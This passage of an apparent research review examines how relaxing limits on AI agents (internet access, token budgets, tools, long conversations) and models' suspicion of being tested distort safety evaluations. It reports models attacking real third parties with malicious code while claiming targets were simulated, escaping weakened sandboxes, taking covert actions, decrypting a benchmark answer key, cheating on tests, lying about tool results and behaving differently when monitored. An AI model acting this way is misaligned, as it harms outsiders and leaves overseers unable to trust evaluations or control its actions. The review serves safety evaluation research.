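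The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Of the AI cases, this is the closest to a planned lifting of a restriction, and it suggests that such actions can occur even when a model has not been falsely told that it is offline.

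### Why accidents do not give a rate

A single well-investigated accident can prove that a failure mechanism exists. The Ariane 5 accident showed that a guidance system with a good record could fail because it was moved to a faster rocket. But investigators normally start work because something has gone wrong, and reused software that works in a new machine rarely gets a report. Accident reports therefore cannot show how often lifting restrictions leads to accidents.

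Even a thorough search for accidents may not produce a useful rate. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had entered a real organization's systems, or about one in 23,500. By contrast, Mythos 5 scored 82% in the later simulation. The review included many runs in which the model may never have had both an open connection and a reason to look outside the exercise, while the simulation always set an impossible task and used an automated auditor to try to provoke bad behaviour. Neither figure measures how often harm follows when isolation fails in ordinary work, which is what a developer would want to know.

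The searches can also miss cases. Anthropic's first review overlooked a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. METR's initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties (METR, 2026). These results make it less likely that many such intrusions went unnoticed, but most of the scanned runs probably gave the model no opportunity to commit one.

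Comparisons between a few accidents are just as unreliable. In July, Anthropic said that only the newest of its three models had stopped on its own after finding that its target was real. It said this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. When researchers later replayed the newest model's run from the point where it had stopped, the model backed away within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays.

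## Experiments that change a model's budget, tools or length of conversation

Accidents usually involve several changes at once, so it is hard to tell what effect lifting any one restriction had. In an experiment, researchers can isolate a single change by running the same model under a limit and again with the limit relaxed, then comparing the results.

### Larger token budgets

Most tests of AI agents stop each run after a set number of tokens, because long runs are expensive. In research published in March 2026, AISI and the testing company Irregular raised the limits on their private hacking tasks, AISI to 50 million tokens per run and Irregular to 1,000 turns. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models productively used budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to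 50 million tokens.

Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points per doubling. Many attackers could also afford the larger budget, since an average run cost about $10 and none cost more than $60.

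Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed cap cuts off the hardest ones first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures this with a time horizon, the length of task (judged by how long a skilled person would take) at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. One recent model's horizon on hacking tasks was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no plateau, on this simulation and another of an industrial control system.

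Other kinds of task respond very differently. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. They ran each task ten times per model, and in half the runs they told the model how good each answer was. The table compares each benchmark's usual budget with the largest one they tried.

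| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

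The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because testers already allow millions of tokens on them, so the comparison starts from a high budget. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on them by about 25%, according to AISI.

Very long software projects need far more than the $1 to $10 that many software benchmarks let a model spend. *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI developed with METR, asks a model to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit almost perfectly in 14 hours, at a cost of $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. A $10 cap would have ended the model's run after about 4% of that spending. The model may have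 seen the original program in its training data, so the result could overstate how well it would do with unfamiliar code.

### Plotting success against budget

A tester can see how much a cap matters by plotting the success rate against the number of tokens. The tester runs each task several times with the largest affordable budget and records how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded. If there are *N* runs in total, the height of the curve at budget *t* is

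*S*(*t*) = (number of runs that succeeded within *t* tokens) / *N*.

The horizontal axis normally uses a logarithmic scale, so that each tenfold increase takes up the same width.

This curve can never fall, because a run that succeeds within 2 million tokens also counts as a success at every larger budget. The score at the cap is therefore a lower bound on what the same model would achieve with more tokens and the same set-up. The claim that a model cannot do a task covers every budget, so one success at 30 million tokens refutes it, however many runs failed at 10 million. Lifting the cap can overturn this conclusion more easily than any other a tester might draw from a capped test.

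The slope at the right-hand edge indicates how much the cap may be hiding. McFadyen and colleagues calculate it from the last doubling:

*g* = [*S*(cap) − *S*(cap/2)] / log₁₀2.

Suppose a model solves 40% of tasks with 25 million tokens and 43% with 50 million. Then *g*, the gain in score for each tenfold increase in budget, is 3/0.301, or about 10 percentage points. The researchers call growth weak if *g* is below 1. All ten models that AISI tested on its shorter hacking tasks still had a *g* above 1 at 50 million tokens, so their scores are lower bounds on what they can do.

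A flat curve is better evidence of a real limit. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual budget, so more tokens alone would probably not change their scores. But a model might still do better with different tools or a different way of dividing up the work. The curve also has to be flat for the model in question. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds a plateau for models from every release period it examines, but also finds that the largest useful budget has grown over time, so a cap that was high enough for an older model may be too low for a newer one.

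These curves can also overstate what users would get. McFadyen and colleagues scored each run by its best answer, even if the model later replaced it with a worse one. When they counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. This difference matters less for hacking, where an attacker can often tell whether an attempt worked. Using a long run to estimate the score under a small budget also assumes that the model would have worked the same way under that budget, which may be false if it is told its budget and plans accordingly.

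It is still uncertain how far the pattern extends beyond cybersecurity. joelbkr writes in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that METR does not yet know the limits of adding tokens, and that some tasks, such as large projects that divide into parts, seem to benefit more than others.

### The same request in chat and with tools

The budget experiments measured what models can do, while experiments with tools also measure whether models will carry out harmful requests. They usually give a model the same request in an ordinary chat and again when it can use tools. *AgentHarm (2024)*, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, reported early on that models refused similar tasks more often as chatbots than as agents.

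In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave AgentHarm's requests to eight open-weight models, changing the setting one step at a time to find out where refusals disappear. They began with plain chat, then added instructions encouraging the models to act as agents, then showed them the relevant tools while still asking for an answer in words, and finally told them to use a tool. The table gives the share of harmful requests that four of the models refused.

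| Model | Plain chat | Agent instructions | Tools visible | Told to use a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 82.6% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 85.0% | 78.0% |

The agent instructions made little difference, but refusals fell in all eight models once the tools were visible. The models' internal activity still differed between harmful and harmless requests, so the fall was not simply a failure to detect harm. Another model judged the answers in the first two conditions, while software checked for harmful tool calls in the last two, but a fall in refusals from 94% to 10% is too large for this change in scoring alone to explain.

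Withholding tools prevents harmful actions, but it also means the model is tested in the setting where it is most likely to refuse. The refusal rate from that setting is weak evidence of how often the same model would refuse with tools.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on 2,304 prompts, written in matched sets to compare the same request in chat and with tools. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools, depending on the model. The tool versions named particular tools, so the wording changed along with the setting. Command R 7B had the lowest figure, but mostly because it seldom used tools. It called one on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

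Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found the same complication in leading commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted no forbidden action in 80% of its runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models, but it used no tools in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one tool call, each of the six models avoided forbidden actions in only 11% to 24%. These rates are low partly because the researchers counted any use of a data-access tool as forbidden in most scenarios. Still, changing Claude's instructions or software so that it used tools more readily could remove much of its apparent advantage. Instructions had a large effect on the other models too. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden actions in 73% of runs with a safety reminder and 16% with encouragement to use its tools.

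Cartagena and Teixeira also tested a restriction directly, by running models with and without software that blocked forbidden tool calls. Blocking reduced leaks of personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. It made no detectable difference to how often the models attempted forbidden calls, although the study could have missed a difference smaller than about 10 points. This is another reason to count attempts as well as harms.

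The drop in refusals varies greatly between studies. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically (2026)* tested models that handle images as well as text and found that failures to refuse rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points with tools. For Claude Opus 4.6, they rose from 13.6% to 18.1%.

Fewer refusals also do not always mean more harm. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety? (2026)* compared models with scientific agents built on them. Under an automated attack, GPT-5.5 refused 80% of harmful requests alone but only 6% and 8% inside two of the agents, and the attack's success rate rose from 2% to 60% in both. When harmful requests were made directly, GPT-6-Luna refused 46% alone and 8.7% inside one agent, yet successful harmful answers fell slightly, from 2.7% to 1.3%.

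Extra software can make a model safer. In *The A-R Behavioral Space (2026)*, a DeepSeek model working as an agent carried out 43% of malicious requests in the simplest set-up and none when the software added a step for reflection. Because added software can make a model more or less safe, a developer has to test the agent it intends to release.

### Longer conversations

Safety tests often consist of one message and one reply. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged, without giving figures, that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many more messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

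*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) measured a decline of this kind in three open models. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing a harmful request, and a classifier labelled every reply safe or unsafe. Depending on the model and the request, 85% to 100% of first replies were safe. By the sixth reply the range was 38% to 61%, and by the fifty-first it was 15% to 44%.

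The experiment used only two harmful requests and one classifier, so the exact rates are weak evidence about other models and topics. It does provide some evidence that a conversation's history affects the model's replies, because the replies kept getting worse even though the classifier generally rated the simulated user's messages as safer over time. However, the classifier may have missed harmful aims behind messages that looked harmless.

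Length and persistence increased together in that study. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, kept the length fixed and changed only where the warning signs appeared. With three experienced mental health support workers, they wrote nine scenarios in which a user asks for everyday help while showing signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. Every conversation had 21 user messages before the reply being assessed. One version put all five signs in the last message, and the other spread them across the conversation. The support workers decided what an adequate reply would be.

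Across more than 7,400 conversations, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick met the standard 26% to 59% of the time when the warning signs appeared in one message, but only 3% to 6% of the time when they were spread across the conversation. For Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, the range was 68% to 97% when the signs appeared together and 59% to 87% when they were spread out. A tester who uses long conversations could therefore still miss the problem by putting all the warning signs in one message.

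*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and Zhou, 2025) found that ordinary ability also suffers when a task is given in pieces over several turns. Across 15 models, performance was 39% lower on average than when the same tasks were given as one complete instruction. The models' best attempts were only somewhat worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts grew greatly.

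Later work suggests that developers can repair much of this loss. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to miscommunication rather than a lack of ability. The researchers reduced the loss by having a separate component turn the user's messages into explicit instructions. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that extra training largely closed the gap in five models, guided by the answers each model gave when it had the full instructions.

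OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) also reports that safe responses in long test conversations improved by 50% in cases involving suicide or self-harm and by 16% in those involving harm to others. It does not give the rates before or after, so it is unclear how often the safeguards still fail. OpenAI concentrated on acute danger, while Peart and colleagues used signs that fell short of a crisis, so their poor results for GPT-5.5 do not contradict OpenAI's report.

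### Why a failure usually outlasts a pass

Lifting a restriction normally adds new situations without removing the old ones. A model with 50 million tokens can still do whatever it did with 2 million, and a user who can send 100 messages can still stop after one. If a model behaves dangerously under tight limits, that remains a warning after the limits are lifted, because the same situation will usually still arise. Passing a restricted test may no longer be reassuring, because the model may behave dangerously in the new situations, which the test didn't cover.

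In tests of dangerous abilities, the words "pass" and "fail" can mislead, because success at the task is the worrying result. A model's failure to complete a simulated attack is reassuring, but the model may succeed if given more tokens.

The asymmetry has exceptions, because sometimes the limit causes the failure. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says that AISI keeps a cap of 2.5 million tokens in one series of tests so that it can compare models over time. GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest tasks with the cap, and at all six without it. Here the cap made a dangerous ability look smaller, but a cap could also make a useful agent look unsafe. Suppose the maintenance agent deletes an old backup and runs out of tokens before it finishes the new one. The testers would record lost data, but a larger budget might prevent the loss.

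Testers can also change an agent's work unintentionally through details of the test environment, such as a folder's name or the operating system. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) describes coding agents that skipped login checks and simplified error handling when they worked in folders with names such as "test" or "demo". The same agents might include those protections in a folder with a neutral name. Microsoft also gave four models the same prompts on Linux and Windows. One wrote its program in Python on Linux but used Microsoft's .NET platform on Windows, so a security review of the Linux version would not have covered the Windows code. The article gives no failure rates.

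A successful attack in a test can be misleading too. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a research post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), searched past test records for successes that relied on loopholes. In at least 4.8% of the records from one internal hacking benchmark, the model succeeded by crashing the target server without exploiting the intended weakness. On two public benchmarks, cheating accounted for well under 1%. NIST also cites a test by the company Scale AI in which blocking a website that hosted many benchmarks lowered models' performance by about 15%. Open internet access had inflated their scores, so the more restricted test measured their skill better.

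NIST holds that a solution undermines the validity of a measurement if it defeats the tester's intent, even if the model broke no written rule. Such a success is poor evidence that the model has the skill being tested. It may still be evidence that the model tends to take shortcuts, which would matter more once it has access to live systems.

A tester who suspects that a limit caused a failure can rerun the failed tasks with only that limit relaxed. Running 100 failed hacking tasks five more times each, at up to $60 per run, would cost at most $30,000. Checking the passes is harder because the tester has to find the situations that the limit prevented.

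## Experiments that change whether a model thinks it is being tested

A folder named "test" can change how a coding agent works even if the agent never considers whether anyone is assessing it. Other experiments try to change that judgment directly while keeping the task the same. They bear on three claims that are easy to confuse:

- The model suspects that it is in a test.
- The suspicion changes what it does.
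- The change is strategic, meaning that the model behaves well in order to pass and would behave worse if it were confident that the situation was real.

There is strong evidence that recent models often suspect they are being tested. The evidence that this suspicion changes their behaviour is mixed, and there is little evidence that the change is strategic.

### How researchers detect suspicion

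The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to ask the model what it thinks is going on. But the question can suggest the idea of a test, so the answer may overstate how much the model suspected one beforehand. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave eight models simulated hacking exercises that were really tests of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend. When they asked Claude Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified it as at least partly an alignment test, but it had raised that possibility in its own reasoning in only 2% of runs.

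Asking models whether they are being tested can also show what gives a test away. Models could not reliably tell UK AISI's simulated coding work from real work, but UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* reports that three Claude models, when asked, could reliably distinguish its alignment tests from harmless real use. The simulated setting had become realistic enough, but the models could still recognise the tests from the tasks they contained.

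Researchers can instead read a model's reasoning, the text it writes before it answers or acts, and count how often the model mentions a test. This captures suspicion that the model raises without being asked, but the count depends heavily on the scoring. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) had another model judge the outputs of several open models. On a cautious four-point scale, about 3% to 6% of outputs from the trained versions of Olmo 3 showed some awareness. When the judge scored the same outputs from 0 to 100, 57% to 67% scored above zero.

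A model can also mention testing more often for reasons that have little to do with recognizing tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model made about 30% more of these comments than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the rise mainly to more frequent and differently worded refusals, and less to a change in how the model reasons about tests.

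A model can also recognize a test without writing anything about it. This is a growing concern because models can now do more thinking without writing it down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's research, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. Earlier models could only manage problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

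Probes look for recognition inside the model. Heidari and colleagues used 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt presented a task as coming from a real user and the other presented the same task as part of an evaluation. They recorded the model's internal activity *a* for each prompt, as a long list of numbers, and averaged the differences:

*v* = average of [*a*(real use) − *a*(evaluation)].

The score for a new prompt *x* is the dot product *a*(*x*) · *v*, after rescaling *v* to length one. A higher score means the model's activity is more like its activity in real use. In all six models, at the layer where the probe worked best, a random real conversation scored higher than a random benchmark question more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

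The probe scores barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test, with a correlation below 0.19. The model may represent the difference between tests and real conversations without using it. The benchmark questions also differed from the real conversations in topic, style and length, so the probe may have partly detected those differences. Heidari and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the pairs that defined the probe were closely matched.

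Anthropic has a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool found signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a software benchmark, 16% of a test of destructive coding, and under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. This is good evidence that the model treats tests differently from ordinary chat, but it does not show how the model would treat real coding work.

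### Changing the suspicion

Detecting suspicion does not show whether it matters. Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as

ED = *P*_T − *P*_D,

where *P*_T is the rate of some behaviour in test-like settings and *P*_D is its rate in settings like real use. In their invented example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and its developer considers anything up to 10% acceptable in use. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%, so the model passes the test but is well over the limit.

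A tester has to compare a model's behavior in the two kinds of setting, because an average over both can't show whether the behavior differs between them. If the tester samples both equally, a model that misbehaves half the time in each gets the same average as one that always misbehaves in one and never in the other.

Researchers can study how a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behavior by changing its reasoning or internal activity while keeping the scenario the same. This avoids a problem that arises when comparing runs in which the model mentioned a test with runs in which it did not. The scenarios that look most artificial may also be the most extreme, so the two groups can differ in more than suspicion.

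In a 2025 study, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, trained models not to take covert actions, which are actions a model hides from the people it works for. The training made covert actions rarer, but it also made the models more aware of their situation. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, covert actions became more common when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being in a test, and less common when they introduced it. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognizing the tests. Heidari and colleagues note that stated awareness also rose sharply after training meant only to improve models' capabilities, so a developer can increase it without intending to.

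Results from open models are mixed. Heidari and colleagues cite work by Aranguri and Bloom in which stated awareness of being tested caused the model Kimi K2.5 to refuse more requests on a safety benchmark. They also cite Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who inserted prewritten passages about tests into several models' reasoning and also compared runs in which the models produced such passages themselves. Both methods showed only a limited effect on behaviour.

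Suppressing a model's internal signs of test awareness doesn't always make its behaviour worse. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used steering, which adds or removes a pattern in a model's internal activity as it runs. Suppressing awareness did not increase self-preservation in either of the two models steered. In Qwen3-30B-Thinking, steering against awareness and steering towards it both lowered the rate of self-preservation, from 33.2% to 22.4% in one case and 27.0% in the other. If awareness had been hiding the behaviour, suppressing it should have raised the rate. But this model's results varied a lot, and the fall in both directions suggests that steering may have disturbed something else, so this is only modest evidence that awareness made no difference.

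Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) identified one such side effect in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They looked for neurons, the individual units of a network, whose activity differed most between sentences about being in a test and the rest of the model's reasoning. They then fixed each of 5,000 such neurons at its average activity in the rest of the reasoning. Before this change, the models mentioned a test in 12.6% to 51.8% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. Afterwards, they did so in at most 1.4% of runs. Fixing randomly chosen neurons in the same way had little effect.

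In one model, QwQ-32B, refusals of harmful requests fell too, but this does not show that suspicion had been causing the refusals. They also fell in runs where the model had not mentioned a test, and the written mentions accounted for only 4% to 10% of the decrease. Many of the same neurons also pushed the model directly towards refusing. When the researchers preserved that push, refusals fell only about half as much, while mentions of a test stayed rare.

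An experiment that suppresses a model's awareness of being tested and finds worse behaviour may therefore overstate the effect of that awareness. Feng and colleagues raise this doubt about earlier steering experiments, including some that Anthropic published in 2025, in which safety-related behaviour changed along with awareness. Their own results don't rule out an effect of unspoken awareness, since the model's written mentions of testing and the direct effect of steering on behaviour don't explain the whole decrease.

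A model's behaviour can also change without the model saying it suspects a test. Heidari and colleagues describe an experiment by Deckenbach and co-authors, who trained models on invented documents about how evaluations are designed. The models then scored as safer on safety benchmarks without mentioning that they were being tested.

### Fake surroundings and real judges

A model may take a harmful action in a test because it suspects its surroundings are fake and expects no real victim, or it may behave better than usual because it suspects someone is assessing its conduct. Tests can therefore overstate or understate the danger in real use, depending on which suspicion is more common.

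GPT-6 Astra is an example of the first problem. In the simulated exercises that Järviniemi and colleagues ran, it wrote in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, and in 32% it tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. It might attempt such attacks less often in a real exercise, but the researchers do not dismiss them because they were outside the task it had been given.

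Järviniemi and colleagues also tested whether the model attacked because it believed it was in a simulation. They started from AISI's July 2026 incident with Mythos 5, in which the model's unauthorized actions affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software developer while describing that person as simulated.

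The researchers replayed this run in a simulation, starting just before the model submitted the code. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the developer was real and the internet was live. With about four added, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would do harm and was outside the exercise. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

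The edits changed what the model wrote about the target but not what it did. Anthropic found much the same pattern when it replayed its own incident with Mythos 5. This model's belief that its target was simulated looks more like an excuse for continuing than the reason it attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and note that all the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated.

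### Better behaviour and more suspicion

Newer Claude models did much better in AISI's 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Claude Opus 5.5. But the newer models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or test awareness explains the improvement.

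A low rate can have other causes too. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver the code either, but in its reasoning it mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might try in a setting where the attack was easier.

The same question arises with Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, where something outside the sandbox would help them finish the task. Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to misbehave much less often than earlier models.

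*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that it was in a test more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in AISI's own testing, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

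The suspicion makes the 3.1% less reassuring, and a short calculation shows by how much. Suppose that the model suspects a test in a share *s* of sandbox runs. Let *r*₁ be its rate of misbehaviour in those runs and *r*₀ its rate in the others. The overall rate is

*r* = *s* × *r*₁ + (1 − *s*) × *r*₀.

In the worst case, suspicion prevents all misbehaviour, so *r*₁ is zero and *r*₀ is *r*/(1 − *s*). The table gives this worst case for an overall rate of 3.1%.

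| Share of runs with suspicion | Highest possible rate in the other runs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 6.2% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 96% | 78% |

If the newer model suspects a test in fewer than about 92% of the sandbox runs, its rate in the other runs must be below Mythos 5's overall rate of 39%. If it suspects a test more often than that, these runs alone cannot rule out that it is just as bad as Mythos 5 when it suspects nothing. AISI's 96% figure comes from a different test, so it may not apply here. The calculation must also include runs in which the model suspects a test without saying so, and its written reasoning does not show how many there are.

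The worst case is also probably too pessimistic. Considering that a situation might be a test is much weaker than believing it is one, and awareness had little effect in several of the experiments above. Järviniemi and colleagues add that some models state they are in a simulation even during real use, so if suspicion improves behaviour, some of that improvement may carry over to deployment. The 3.1% is still evidence that Mythos 5.2 is safer than Mythos 5, but it is a poor estimate of how often the model would misuse a real gap in a sandbox.

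Anthropic has also looked for signs that awareness of being tested affects the model's choices. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews a transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal signs of awareness connect to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts reached that level, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

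cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. This is a fair criticism, because the 43% could include both a decision to point out that a scenario looks artificial and a decision not to steal a password. Only the second would make the safety results look better than they should.

*Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post, reports that Apollo Research saw so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

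### Whether the change is strategic

A model that suspects it is being tested can behave better without trying to deceive anyone. Developers train models to refuse requests that look like traps, and a contrived test can look like one. The overlap that Feng and colleagues found between test awareness and refusal fits this explanation. Such refusals would still make test results misleading, but they would not mean that the model was hiding other aims.

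Researchers have rarely found direct evidence that models strategically adapt to being tested. Heidari and colleagues used a judge with a separate category for outputs that showed this, and it placed at most 0.2% of any model's outputs there (six in 3,000). However, the six models were fairly small open models, and the researchers had told the judge to choose the lower category when in doubt. The judge would also have missed any strategy that a model kept out of its writing.

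AISI's December research found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them, according to 凤凰网科技. This is closer to strategic behavior, because monitoring changes the risk of getting caught but not the task. But a habit of being careful whenever a prompt mentions monitoring could produce the same result.

The clearest example of a model using its recognition of a test to reach a goal comes from BrowseComp, a web research benchmark. After ordinary searches failed, Claude Opus 4.6 inferred that it was in an evaluation, worked out which one, and decrypted the answer key. Heidari and colleagues report that it succeeded twice and tried 16 more times across 1,266 problems. The model was trying to get the right answer, though, and there is no sign that it was trying to look safe.

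## Forecasts made before release, compared with behaviour in use

Most of the experiments in the last two sections compared one test with another. A developer can also compare a test with real use, by forecasting how often a new model will misbehave and then counting how often it does after release. OpenAI did this for ChatGPT in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

### Replaying real conversations

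The method, deployment simulation, takes the openings of real conversations and has an unreleased model continue them. If people now use model *Y* and the company may replace it with model *X*, the steps are:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with *Y*. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have *X* write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed before.
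4. Count how often each listed kind occurs, using fixed grading instructions.
5. If the company releases *X*, grade its real replies in the same way and compare.

Let *r*(*X* → *Y*) be the rate of one kind of misbehaviour when *X* continues conversations that began with *Y*, and let *r*(*X*) be the rate once *X* is in use. The forecast is that

*r*(*X*) ≈ *r*(*X* → *Y*).

The simulation includes only one reply from the new model, so it can miss problems that build up as a user and *X* respond to each other. OpenAI tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement.

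The study used about 1.3 million conversations with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-5 graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or help with violence, and most of the others concern dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes, so the team could not fit the forecasts to them. The main results use the April forecasts.

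### How accurate the forecasts were

Across the three releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This figure makes the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

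In OpenAI's comparison, the simulation was better at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall than a set of hard prompts, which were real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. Among harmful-content rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the hard prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where they never produced a failure and so could not indicate a direction. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7. Across changes of all sizes, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16.

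The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Mentioning that it is in a test | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
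| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

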